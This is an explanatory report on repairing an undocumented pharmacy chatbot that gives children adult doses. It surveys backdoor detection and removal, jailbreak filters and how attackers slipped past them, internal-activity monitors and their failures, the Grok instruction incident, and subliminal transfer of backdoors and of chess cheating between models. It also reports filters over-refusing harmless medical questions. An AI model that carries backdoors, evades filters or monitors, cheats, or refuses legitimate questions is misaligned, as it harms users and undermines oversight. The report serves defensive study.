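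Messages from customers who first wrote to the pharmacy after the contractor delivered the weights can't be in the training data, so they can serve as a control. If the model predicts old customers' messages clearly better than these, it has probably memorised some of them. The two groups of messages have to be similar, though, because newer ones may be harder to predict simply because they mention products that didn't exist when the contractor trained the model.

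A negative result is much weaker evidence. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that one example leaves only a faint signal in a model trained on a huge amount of text. Near-duplicates blur the signal further, since a text that was never in the data can overlap heavily with one that was. A reworded message may also keep the sensitive details without matching the original. If the engineers' prompts draw out no addresses, other prompts still might.

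Operators also can't test whether a model has memorised a person's details if they don't have those details themselves. Illegal material is similarly hard to test for, because a direct test needs a copy, which the operator may have no right to hold.

### Repairing a backdoor from one reported failure

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests miss it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) reported that such behaviour could persist through safety training.

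By June 2026, *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) could remove several kinds of backdoor without the poisoned data. The operator needs the model's weights, one harmful answer reported by a user, the exact prompt that produced it, and a small set of clean examples. For the clean examples, Gao and colleagues used 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts from a public collection.

The first stage looks for the trigger in the reported prompt. The program calculates the loss of the reported answer, L = −Σ log p(t), where the sum covers every token t in the answer. It then measures how sensitive that loss is to each token of the prompt:

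sᵢ = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

where eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents prompt token i. Trigger tokens tend to score much higher than ordinary words because the attacker trained the model to respond to them. A standard clustering method splits the scores into a high group and a low group, and the high group becomes the suspected trigger. In models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, this found 91–97% of the trigger tokens, and 82–89% of the tokens it flagged were really part of the trigger.

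The clustering returns a high group even when the prompt contains no trigger, so a flagged phrase doesn't prove the model has a backdoor. The engineers should add the phrase to other requests and see whether the answers change.

The second stage breaks the link between trigger and answer. The program inserts the suspected trigger at random positions in the 150 harmful prompts and pairs each prompt with a refusal. It pairs the same prompts with refusals without the trigger too, then trains a LoRA adapter on

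L = L_refuse + D_harmful + D_harmless

Each D is the same kind of divergence penalty as in an ordinary fine-tuning patch. D_harmful applies to harmful prompts without the trigger, which the backdoored model already refuses, and D_harmless applies to ordinary requests. Neither penalty applies to prompts with the trigger, so training can change the model's answers to them.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B, using five kinds of backdoor and four tasks. The Llama models answered 91–99% of harmful requests that contained the trigger before the repair and 0–5% afterwards. Task accuracy fell by one to five percentage points, averaging slightly more than two. The repair also worked on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, taking 23 minutes.

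The researchers removed parts of the method to see which mattered. These are the results for Llama on the sentiment task, across all five backdoors:

| Version | Triggered harmful requests answered | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0–1% | 92–94% |
| No prompts with the trigger | 88–96% | 92–93% |
| No refusal training | 92–98% | 92–93% |
| No penalties | 1–5% | 49% |

Training on refusals without the trigger barely affected the backdoor, which fits the 2024 result. Without the penalties, the backdoor disappeared but accuracy fell to about chance. General-purpose repairs did badly in the same comparison. The Llama models still answered 91–97% of triggered requests after repair with ROME, the fact editor, and 43–98% after the single-example refusal patch, though neither was designed for this fault.

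Patcher has limits that matter to the pharmacy. It assumes that the attacker could change only the training data, not the training procedure, and that refusing is always the right response to a harmful request. AI judges scored the answers, with no human check. The task scores don't measure whether a repaired model would refuse harmless questions about medicines.

The engineers should test variants of any trigger they find. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the harmful behaviour. However, Gao and colleagues reported attack success rates of at most 2% for triggers that varied in position, format or wording, and removed multiple backdoors by repeating the repair.

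### Searching for triggers that nobody has reported

Without a reported failure, the engineers have to find the trigger first. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced a backdoor scanner for open-weight models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner gets the model to repeat memorised examples from its poisoned training data, looks for recurring phrases and ranks them by their effect on the model. It needs no training data or prior knowledge of the trigger. When tested on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. It is mainly suited to triggers that are fixed phrases and may miss those that depend on context.

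Microsoft told The Hacker News (2026) that the scanner has a low false-alarm rate, but missed backdoors are the greater concern here. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model left to write freely would reveal its poisoned examples. Only one of 512 samples was related to the planted behaviour. The backdoor's trigger was a writing style, which makes it a hard case for the scanner, but the result shows that a clean sample is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

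*LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Some of those features detected the trigger without controlling the response, so switching them off wouldn't necessarily repair the model.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. A calculation on the weights ranks every token in the vocabulary, and the top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The method still worked in 10 of 12 cases where the attacker had tried to disguise the change with further training. But in eight models trained specifically to evade the calculation, the trigger no longer came first overall. The main tests used two models with fewer than half a billion weights,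 so the method may not work as well on the pharmacy's model.

False alarms are also likely in a customer-service model. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that the clean models used to develop some earlier detectors apparently had no harmless rules as narrow as a backdoor. The contractor might have taught the pharmacy's model to give a fixed reply whenever a message contains a recall number, and a detector could easily flag that rule as a backdoor.

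The pharmacy could run several of these searches, but a clean result wouldn't prove that the model has no hidden trigger. It should therefore save the exact prompt and answer whenever a customer reports a strange response. A summary of the complaint might leave out the trigger, and Patcher can't find a trigger that isn't in the saved prompt.

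## Wrapping the model in filters, instructions and routing

The pharmacy's model is still answering parents while the engineers search for triggers and train patches. A wrapper can protect those parents without changing the model's weights. A first version might be a few lines of code that send any message containing "dose" or "how many tablets" to a pharmacist. That rule would miss misspellings and unnecessarily send the pharmacist questions about pack sizes.

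### One request through a wrapped system

Suppose a parent writes, "toddler burning up, how many of these can she have", a few messages after asking about adult paracetamol. The input filter checks the message, along with the earlier conversation if the engineers include it, and can stop the request. Otherwise the wrapper puts written instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the conversation and passes everything to the model. The model replies, "Give her two tablets." The output filter checks the reply before the parent receives it. This filter should be given the question as well, because two tablets may be fine for an adult. If it flags the reply, the wrapper discards it and can instead send a fixed message or pass the conversation to another model or a pharmacist.

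| Part | What it works from | What the operator supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The request and earlier messages | Example requests, or a ready-made filter |
| System prompt | Usually the same text for every request | Written rules and the model's prompt format |
| Internal monitor | The model's internal activity | The weights and, usually, labelled examples |
| Output filter | The reply, ideally with the request | Example replies, or a ready-made filter |
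| Fallback | The request | Correct answers, another model or staff |

These parts all work without training records because they depend only on what the model does now. All except the internal monitor would also work if another company hosted the model and the pharmacy had no access to the weights.

### Filters built from written rules

A filter needs examples of what to block, but these can be synthetic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with written lists of permitted and restricted subjects and had a language model generate requests and replies for both. They added translations, rewordings and known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), then fine-tuned smaller language models to tell permitted text from restricted text. For chemical weapons, the permitted list included common medications and school chemistry. The pharmacy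 could permit questions about what a pack contains and restrict statements of a child's dose.

In Anthropic's tests, the system refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts with the filters, compared with 14% without them. The filters also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

Attackers could still get past them by disguising the answer. In one example, the model gave instructions for making hydrochloric acid in the form of a riddle about "winter's breath", which looks harmless to a filter that checks only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a classifier that checks the reply together with the request. To save compute, a lighter monitor screened exchanges first and sent only suspicious ones to the classifier. The table compares four versions, with compute relative to the oldest.

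| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Request and reply checked together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Internal monitor, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clearer than the security gain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but they would uncover one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts outside the main testing programme also broke the third system with a jailbreak that worked across many questions, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

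Most operators would start with a ready-made filter. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including general-purpose models used as filters. The best caught 93–96% of harmful requests or replies. Qwen3Guard, an open-weight filter with 8 billion weights, caught 95.8% of harmful replies in 0.13 seconds each, while GPT-5.2 caught 95.4% in 1.12 seconds. Neither flagged any harmless replies, but the test had only 300 harmless examples, all clear cases, so by the rule of three the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1%.

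An early version of the test also gave one Mistral model a suspiciously high score of 97%. A related Mistral model had written some of the examples, and the score fell to 94% after another model reworded them. If the pharmacy tests a filter on text written by a model, that model should come from a different family than the filter.

Medical questions are harder to filter. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 1,100 dangerous medical requests and 1,000 harmless questions from a medical exam. Llama Guard, Meta's filter, blocked 98.6% of the dangerous requests but also 7.4% of the harmless questions, including one about easing breathing distress in dying patients. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked 0.2% of the harmless questions but missed more than half of the dangerous requests.

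The message a customer sees after a block also matters. On its own, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the dangerous requests. Adding Llama Guard reduced this to 0.1%, but a score for safe and useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 because a bare refusal replaced answers that had directed people to proper care.

These tests look for dangerous requests, but at the pharmacy a parent can ask a reasonable question about paracetamol and get a reply with a dangerous dose. Waibl and colleagues point out that filters classify intent and type of content and don't check facts, so a ready-made filter would probably let "Give her two tablets" through. The pharmacy needs a filter that recognises questions about children's doses, or one that compares any dose in a reply with a pharmacist's table.

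### What a good filter does to a million requests

Suppose the pharmacy builds such a filter and receives 1,000,000 requests a year. The model would answer 1,000 of them with a dangerous dose. The filter catches 95% of those 1,000 and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful requests | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 harmless requests | 4,995 | 994,005 |

The share of blocked requests that are harmless is

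4,995 / (950 + 4,995) ≈ 84%

The filter seldom blocks a harmless request, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1. Even if the filter blocked only 0.05% of harmless requests, they would make up about a third of everything it blocked. At the error rates Li and colleagues measured for Llama Guard, they would make up almost 99%.

Whether 4,995 false alarms are acceptable depends on the fallback. If the wrapper refuses to answer, thousands of customers get no help, and some may have urgent questions. If it sends all 5,945 blocked requests to a pharmacist, the pharmacist will spend about 300 hours a year on them, at three minutes each. Sending every dose question to the pharmacist would be safer, because the filter wouldn't have to predict which answers will be dangerous, but if there are 50,000 such questions, it would take 2,500 hours.

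A second filter with the same error rates could check the replies. If its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, it would catch all but two or three of the remaining 50 harmful cases and wrongly block another 4,970 harmless ones. In practice, both filters might miss the same misspelt medicine name. Combining different kinds of filter helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that an internal monitor and a separate classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did, and that the mixed pair stopped more attacks.

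### Instructions in the system prompt

The quickest fix is to tell the model what to do, for example "Never state a dose for a child. Ask for the child's age and weight, then refer the parent to a pharmacist." The model processes this instruction as ordinary tokens before the conversation, about where a learned prefix would go. The instruction makes some replies more likely and others less likely, but rules none out. Written instructions alone left many toxic and harmful answers in the patching experiments, and an instruction worked best against sexist answers when combined with a weight edit.

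An instruction can also affect requests it wasn't meant for. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) put rules such as "If food is described as weird, then label is negative" in front of restaurant reviews and asked a model whether each review was positive or negative. Where a rule applied, the model gave the right label 68.7% of the time, up from 50.0%. Where it didn't apply, the rule still changed 36.2% of the model's answers. Current models follow instructions far better, so these figures are out of date, but the test is still good. The pharmacy can run it by asking its harmless lookalike questions with and without the new instruction.

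### Sending affected requests elsewhere

Murty and colleagues' own method separates two decisions that a plain instruction leaves to the model. A gate estimates the probability g that a rule applies to input x, and a second component works out the answer under that rule. The result is a weighted average:

p_fixed(y|x) = g · p_rule(y|x) + (1 − g) · p_old(y|x)

If several rules are available, the method uses only the one with the highest g. In the restaurant test, it applied the rules correctly every time and never changed an answer it should have left alone. On real reviews, the gains were about one to four percentage points. The method is harder to use for an operator without records, because the gate and the original model share part of their network. To keep the model from forgetting its original task, the researchers trained the new parts together with that task, using its data. The pharmacy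 would need substitute data for this step. The step also changes the weights, so this design isn't a pure wrapper.

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which leaves the original model unchanged. It keeps a list of corrections, such as a question paired with the right answer. For each new request, a gate estimates the probability that the request falls within the scope of each correction. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a small replacement model reads the request with that correction and writes the answer. Otherwise the original model answers.

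Training the gate and the replacement model requires a set of example corrections, with related and unrelated questions for each, but no records from the original model. With ten corrections in the list, SERAC answered 98.6% of affected questions correctly and changed 0.9% of the other answers. On a harder set, the figures were 91.3% and 2.8%. The gate added about 5 milliseconds to an 87-millisecond request. When the gate gave the correction to the original model instead of the replacement, success on the easier set fell to 48.7%. According to *Update Any Language Model*, a newsletter summary, SERAC's success rate minus its unwanted changes was still about 0.90 with 75 corrections.

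Most of the errors came from the gate. On questions that took some reasoning to connect to a correction, the gate was right 85.5% of the time and the replacement model 98.7%. In a fact-checking test, the gate ignored only 70.6% of statements that resembled a correction but fell outside its scope. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that numbers are part of the problem. The faster version of the gate summarises each text separately before comparing them, and a summary may lose the difference between 105,000 deaths and 111,000. A slower version that compares the two texts word by word reduced unwanted changes in the fact-checking test from 24.7% to 7.4%.

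The pharmacy could avoid some of this difficulty with a broader gate that catches every question about a child's medicine. The fallback could then use a form to ask for the medicine, age and weight, and look up the dose in a table that a pharmacist wrote. The lookup can still pick the wrong row if the parent enters the wrong product, but it can only return doses that are in the table.

### Monitors that read internal activity

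The cheap monitor in Anthropic's system is a probe, a small classifier that works on the numbers inside the model as it processes text. It calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the model's internal state and σ turns the result into a probability. To find w and b, engineers run labelled examples through the model and fit them to the recorded states. The model has already computed h, so the probe adds almost no cost. Cunningham and colleagues averaged its score over several tokens so that a single stray reading couldn't stop an answer. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from jailbreak testing, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

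An operator with the weights can now run probes on live traffic. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that lets a probe stop an answer partway through and lets the operator choose what happens if the probe fails or takes too long. When that happens, the pharmacy might block answers about doses but allow answers about refunds. It would have to train its own probes, since the software doesn't include any.

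A probe that works in testing may not work on customers' conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google's probes performed poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an ordinary probe trained on one set of mathematics problems scored 63.0 on another set, even though the model was the same (50 is guessing and 100 is perfect). Repairs to the model can also make a probe less reliable, because they change the internal states that the probe depends on, so the pharmacy should retest its probes after every patch. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tests remedies that range from realigning the probe without labels to retraining it.

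Some newer tools need no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than trained classifiers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an LLM's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In tests on a deliberately misaligned model, AI investigators with this tool could find the problem without the training data. The researchers have released versions for popular open models. But the tool is trained only to reconstruct the activity, so its descriptions can be wrong about what the model is doing.

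Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations in production. As of December 2026, its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). These monitors may be even less useful for the pharmacy's fault. A probe could probably recognise a question about a child's dose, but if the model has learned the wrong dose, its internal activity may look the same as when it gives a right one.

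### When the wrapper causes the fault

A change to a wrapper can break a system whose model hasn't changed. The clearest public case is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In July 2025 it began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. In an explanation reproduced on the web page *groks instructies*, xAI blamed code that ran before the model and was independent of it.

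At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to that code added old instructions to the ones the model received. They described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok echoed extremist posts. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. Its engineers tested the instructions to find the lines responsible, deleted the added set and simulated the posts that had caused the problem.

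This is the company's account, and outsiders can't check it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called it a flimsy excuse and linked the incident to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into Grok. The model's training may well have made it more responsive to those instructions. Even so, if xAI's timeline is right, a few lines of text changed the bot's behavior overnight without any change to its weights.

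xAI says it normally tests both the model and the complete bot before a release, but this update still reached the public. The pharmacy should rerun its dose and refund questions through the whole system after any change to the code around the model. It should also log the full text that the model receives, because a log of customers' messages alone wouldn't reveal an added instruction.

The code around a filter can also make it fail. When Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of their system, they found that users could receive up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. An instruction such as "Give her two tablets" is only a few tokens long, so it could reach the parent in full. For dose questions, the wrapper should hold back the whole reply until the filter has finished, even though the parent waits a little longer.

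Rules can also interfere with each other. Murty and colleagues wrote seven rules to help a model decide whether a text describes two people as married. The model scored 65.5 out of 100 without rules and 72.9 with all seven, yet six of the seven lowered the score when used alone, one of them to 49.4. When the gate had only one rule, it applied it too often, but with all seven available it often selected a suitable one. Deleting a rule that looks redundant could therefore make the system worse, so the pharmacy needs to test the complete set each time it adds or removes a rule.

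### What stays in the weights

A wrapper can go live within hours, and the pharmacy can remove it just as quickly if it causes trouble. Unlike a weight change, filters and routing also leave the model's answers unchanged for any request that passes through them untouched. A false alarm could still block or reroute a refund question, but the model itself would not be subtly damaged. A system prompt can affect any answer, because it becomes part of every request.

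The model underneath still recommends adult doses for toddlers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without the wrapper, including colleagues who connect it to a new telephone service and don't know why the filter exists. So the engineers should keep testing the bare model alongside the wrapped system. The difference between the two scores shows how many parents would get a dangerous answer if the wrapper failed.

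## Retraining, copying into a new model, or replacing it

A wrapper leaves the faulty weights on the pharmacy's servers, so the pharmacy needs another model to get rid of them. It can't retrain in the strict sense, by correcting the bad examples and repeating the original training, because the contractor's data and code are gone. The engineers can only produce or choose a different model for the same job.

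The old model's operators could train a new model on documented data or switch to a model that someone else has trained. They could also use distillation, which trains a new model (the student) on the answers of the old model (the teacher).

### What a new training run costs

Engineers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the weights. For each token, the program does about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the weights should change. A model the size of the pharmacy's, trained on 2 trillion tokens, needs

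6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations

If one of Nvidia's H100 chips does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 58,000 GPU-hours, or nine and a half days on 256 chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an hourly price per chip of $2.74 in actual transactions in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. At those prices, the run would cost between $160,000 and $206,000.

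Rental prices change quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, an increase that would have added about $38,000 to the same run. Newer chips are faster but cost more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. At that price, a B200 would have to do about three and a half times as much useful work per hour as an H100 at $2.74 to cost the same per operation.

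A fine-tuning patch is far cheaper. Ten passes over 4,000 examples of 250 tokens each come to 10 million tokens. Training on them takes at most about 18 minutes on one H100 and costs about a dollar. Training an adapter takes less time, because the program can skip part of the calculation for the frozen weights.

The formula leaves out most other costs. The engineers would have to collect and clean the text, make trial runs, restart failed runs and test the result. If three engineers worked on this for six months at $15,000 a month each, their pay would be $270,000, more than the computing would cost. The cost also grows with the amount of text. At 15 trillion tokens, the computing alone would cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million.

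The result would be a base model that hasn't been trained to handle refunds. The pharmacy would still need substitute data to teach it customer service and a pharmacist's answers to teach it doses. The model might also have learned the same bad advice from public text, but the engineers could then search that text for the cause.

### Why the same recipe gives different answers

Even an operator who retrained a model with every record would probably get one that answers some questions differently. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained one recipe with three seeds and got average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

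Models with averages this close can still differ on many individual answers. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models differing only in their seed reach nearly equal accuracy but disagree on individual predictions. In experiments with BERT, an older kind of language model, changing the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement than changing the pretraining seed. Even if the pharmacy recovered the contractor's files and repeated only the fine-tune, it would have to check its refund answers again.

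van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, made 45 new training runs of small models, with 14 million to 410 million weights. Training mostly went the same way each time, but a few runs were outliers. The release also contained a mistake in its records. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the models supposed to differ in their starting weights did not, and had to train two replacements. They could discover this because the models and their documentation were public.

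### Moving to a successor

A successor from the same family costs the pharmacy nothing to pretrain and usually scores higher than the old model. It can still get wrong what the old model got right. The updates that Sheng and Lu studied show how little the average reveals about this:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Old model's correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
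| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 points | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +12.7 points | 132 of 559 (23.6%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | GSM8K | +35.6 points | 32 of 657 (4.9%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | HumanEval (programming) | +6.1 points | 17 of 86 (19.8%) |

Lucky guesses account for some of the multiple-choice losses. With ten options per question, the guessing formula used earlier for negative flips predicts about 110 of Qwen's 365 losses. Guessing can't explain much of the loss in mathematics, where the models had to produce a number. In one example, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated $7,425 a week. Qwen3 answered $2,925, the total for a week with one weekday instead of five.

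On MMLU-Pro, the answers a successor lost were largely ones the old model had been unsure of. The old model's low confidence identified the losses with scores of 0.74 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing. On the two programming tests, the scores were between 0.44 and 0.70, so the pharmacy also needs to retest the answers its old model gives confidently.

Other software can also depend on the old model's behavior. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* points out that regressions can disrupt later processing steps even when average performance improves. If the ordering system expects an order number on the first line, a new model that begins with a polite sentence could break it.

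The pharmacy would have to fine-tune the successor for its own work and run all the tests it would use for a repair, including the dose questions. It would also need to make new adapters and retrain any internal monitors, because the existing ones depend on the old model's weights and internal states. The successor may have inherited the fault, especially if the fault came from the base model's training text.

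### What distillation copies

Distillation lets the pharmacy keep some of the old model's skill with refunds and deliveries. The engineers collect customers' questions, have the old model answer them, and train another model, called the student, on the text. For questions about doses, they use the pharmacist's answers instead. If the student is an existing model with 7 billion weights, training on 100 million tokens takes about three GPU-hours, plus the time the old model needs to write the answers.

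The student can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Training does this by lowering the same kind of divergence that a fine-tuning patch uses as a penalty. The probabilities contain more information than the text alone. For example, when the teacher writes "five", they might show that it also gave "ten" a 20% chance. Matching probabilities is easiest when the teacher and student share a tokeniser.

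The extra information can include things the pharmacy doesn't want. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger, then trained students on general instructions without the backdoor examples. Students that learned from the teachers' text refused about 1% of triggered requests on average, hardly more than before training. Students that copied the probabilities refused 57.5%, and one refused 85.5%.

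Broad knowledge passed through text much more easily. Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned another teacher on school science questions, then used its answers to unrelated instructions to train a small Qwen model. The student's science score rose from 50.0% to 57.3%. With answers from a teacher without the science training, the score was 49.2%. Text seems safer when a hidden trigger is the main worry, but it still transfers knowledge beyond its subject.

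General attitudes can also spread through text, even between different families of models. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. Both copies answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and the researchers trained student models on only the correct answers. They then tested the students on imaginary business decisions. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, avoided the harmful option 51.5% of the time after training on the cautious copy's answers and 28.1% of the time after training on the reckless copy's.

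The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers and almost disappeared for Granite. It also didn't consistently change how often students refused harmful requests. Still, the Qwen results suggest that if the pharmacy's model gives bad dose advice because it is careless about harm in general, even its good refund answers could pass some of that carelessness on to a student.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported another kind of transfer, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on them. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than it did before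 fine-tuning.

In the original experiments, this happened only when teacher and student came from the same base model. For example, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose both models start from the same weights and a small change Δ_T gave the teacher its trait. The trait changes the teacher's outputs on the number lists by about JΔ_T, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

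Δ_S = η · JᵀJΔ_T

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η · ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the training text is about. If the two models start from different weights, their matrices J differ and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation doesn't show how strong the effect will be, or whether the trait will appear in the student's answers.

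More serious traits than a fondness for owls can spread this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher that cheated at chess. Both had the same base model. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. They also gave a teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that learned to match its probabilities on number lists answered in French 23.5% of the time when given a woman's name, and never when given a man's. A student trained only on the text of the lists reached at most 17.0%, and needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. Training on text alone therefore makes it harder for a backdoor to transfer, but doesn't prevent it.

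### Whether a different base model is enough

Tang, Anand and Paulo have since found that teacher and student don't need to share a starting model. They tested animal preferences in small models and counted how often a student's preference was stronger than that of every control student. The last column covers only the students that passed this test.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the chance of naming the animal |
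|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

These students learned from number lists as text, and they picked up much less of the teacher's preference when teacher and student were different models than when they were the same model. But when students wrote their own text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for it, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In one set of these comparisons, students that shared the teacher's model did not consistently pick up more of the preference.

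It isn't clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Most of the experiments used models with 160 million weights, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after training that had damaged the student's writing. Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass a letter-counting skill from Qwen to Nvidia's Nemotron, but the skill did not transfer. Nief and colleagues found that the effect in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model depended heavily on the adapter's size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one case, the student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without it. Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

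Cleaning the text is an unreliable defence. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the numbers with random ones that occurred equally often, and between 40% and 92% of the effect survived in their Pythia models. Tang and Yen had another model rewrite the teachers' answers, and the difference between students remained. Excluding the roughly 2% of tokens on which the two teachers disagreed reduced that difference by 59% for Granite and 29% for a Qwen student. The pharmacy couldn't easily do this, because it has no second teacher that differs only in the fault.

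An operator who doesn't know the old model's lineage can't tell from model names whether a student shares the same base. The pharmacy can check by running the tests for finding a base model on both the old model and the student it plans to use, without tracing their full lineage. If the two are related, it should pick another student.

An unrelated student lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, so the pharmacy should train two copies of the student, one on the old model's answers and the other, as a control, on a trusted model's answers to the same questions. If the first copy gives clearly more careless answers about medicines that weren't in the training data, the old model is probably the cause. If the pharmacy can't find a trusted model or an unrelated student, it would be safer to skip distillation and have staff write the examples.

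### Open models with complete records

Moving to another model without records would leave the pharmacy in the same position when the next fault appears. A few developers publish nearly everything. *Apertus 1.5* (October 2026) comes with its weights, training and evaluation code, all its training datasets and a checkpoint from each stage after pretraining. One version has 8 billion weights, close to the size of the pharmacy's model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (September 2026) describes a 16-billion-weight model from the chipmaker AMD that uses 2.8 billion weights for each token. AMD released the data mixtures, code, test procedures and checkpoints from every major stage.

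*SwaFlow* (2026), released in November, offers even finer records. It includes 386 saved training states, and anyone can resume training from them or regenerate the data used at any step. An engineer could find when a fault appeared and read the data the model had just trained on. SwaFlow's models are research models of an unusual type, so the pharmacy probably wouldn't use one to serve customers. But the licence for their training text, Dolma 3 Mix, permits redistribution, so an operator who wants to train a new model could start with that text.

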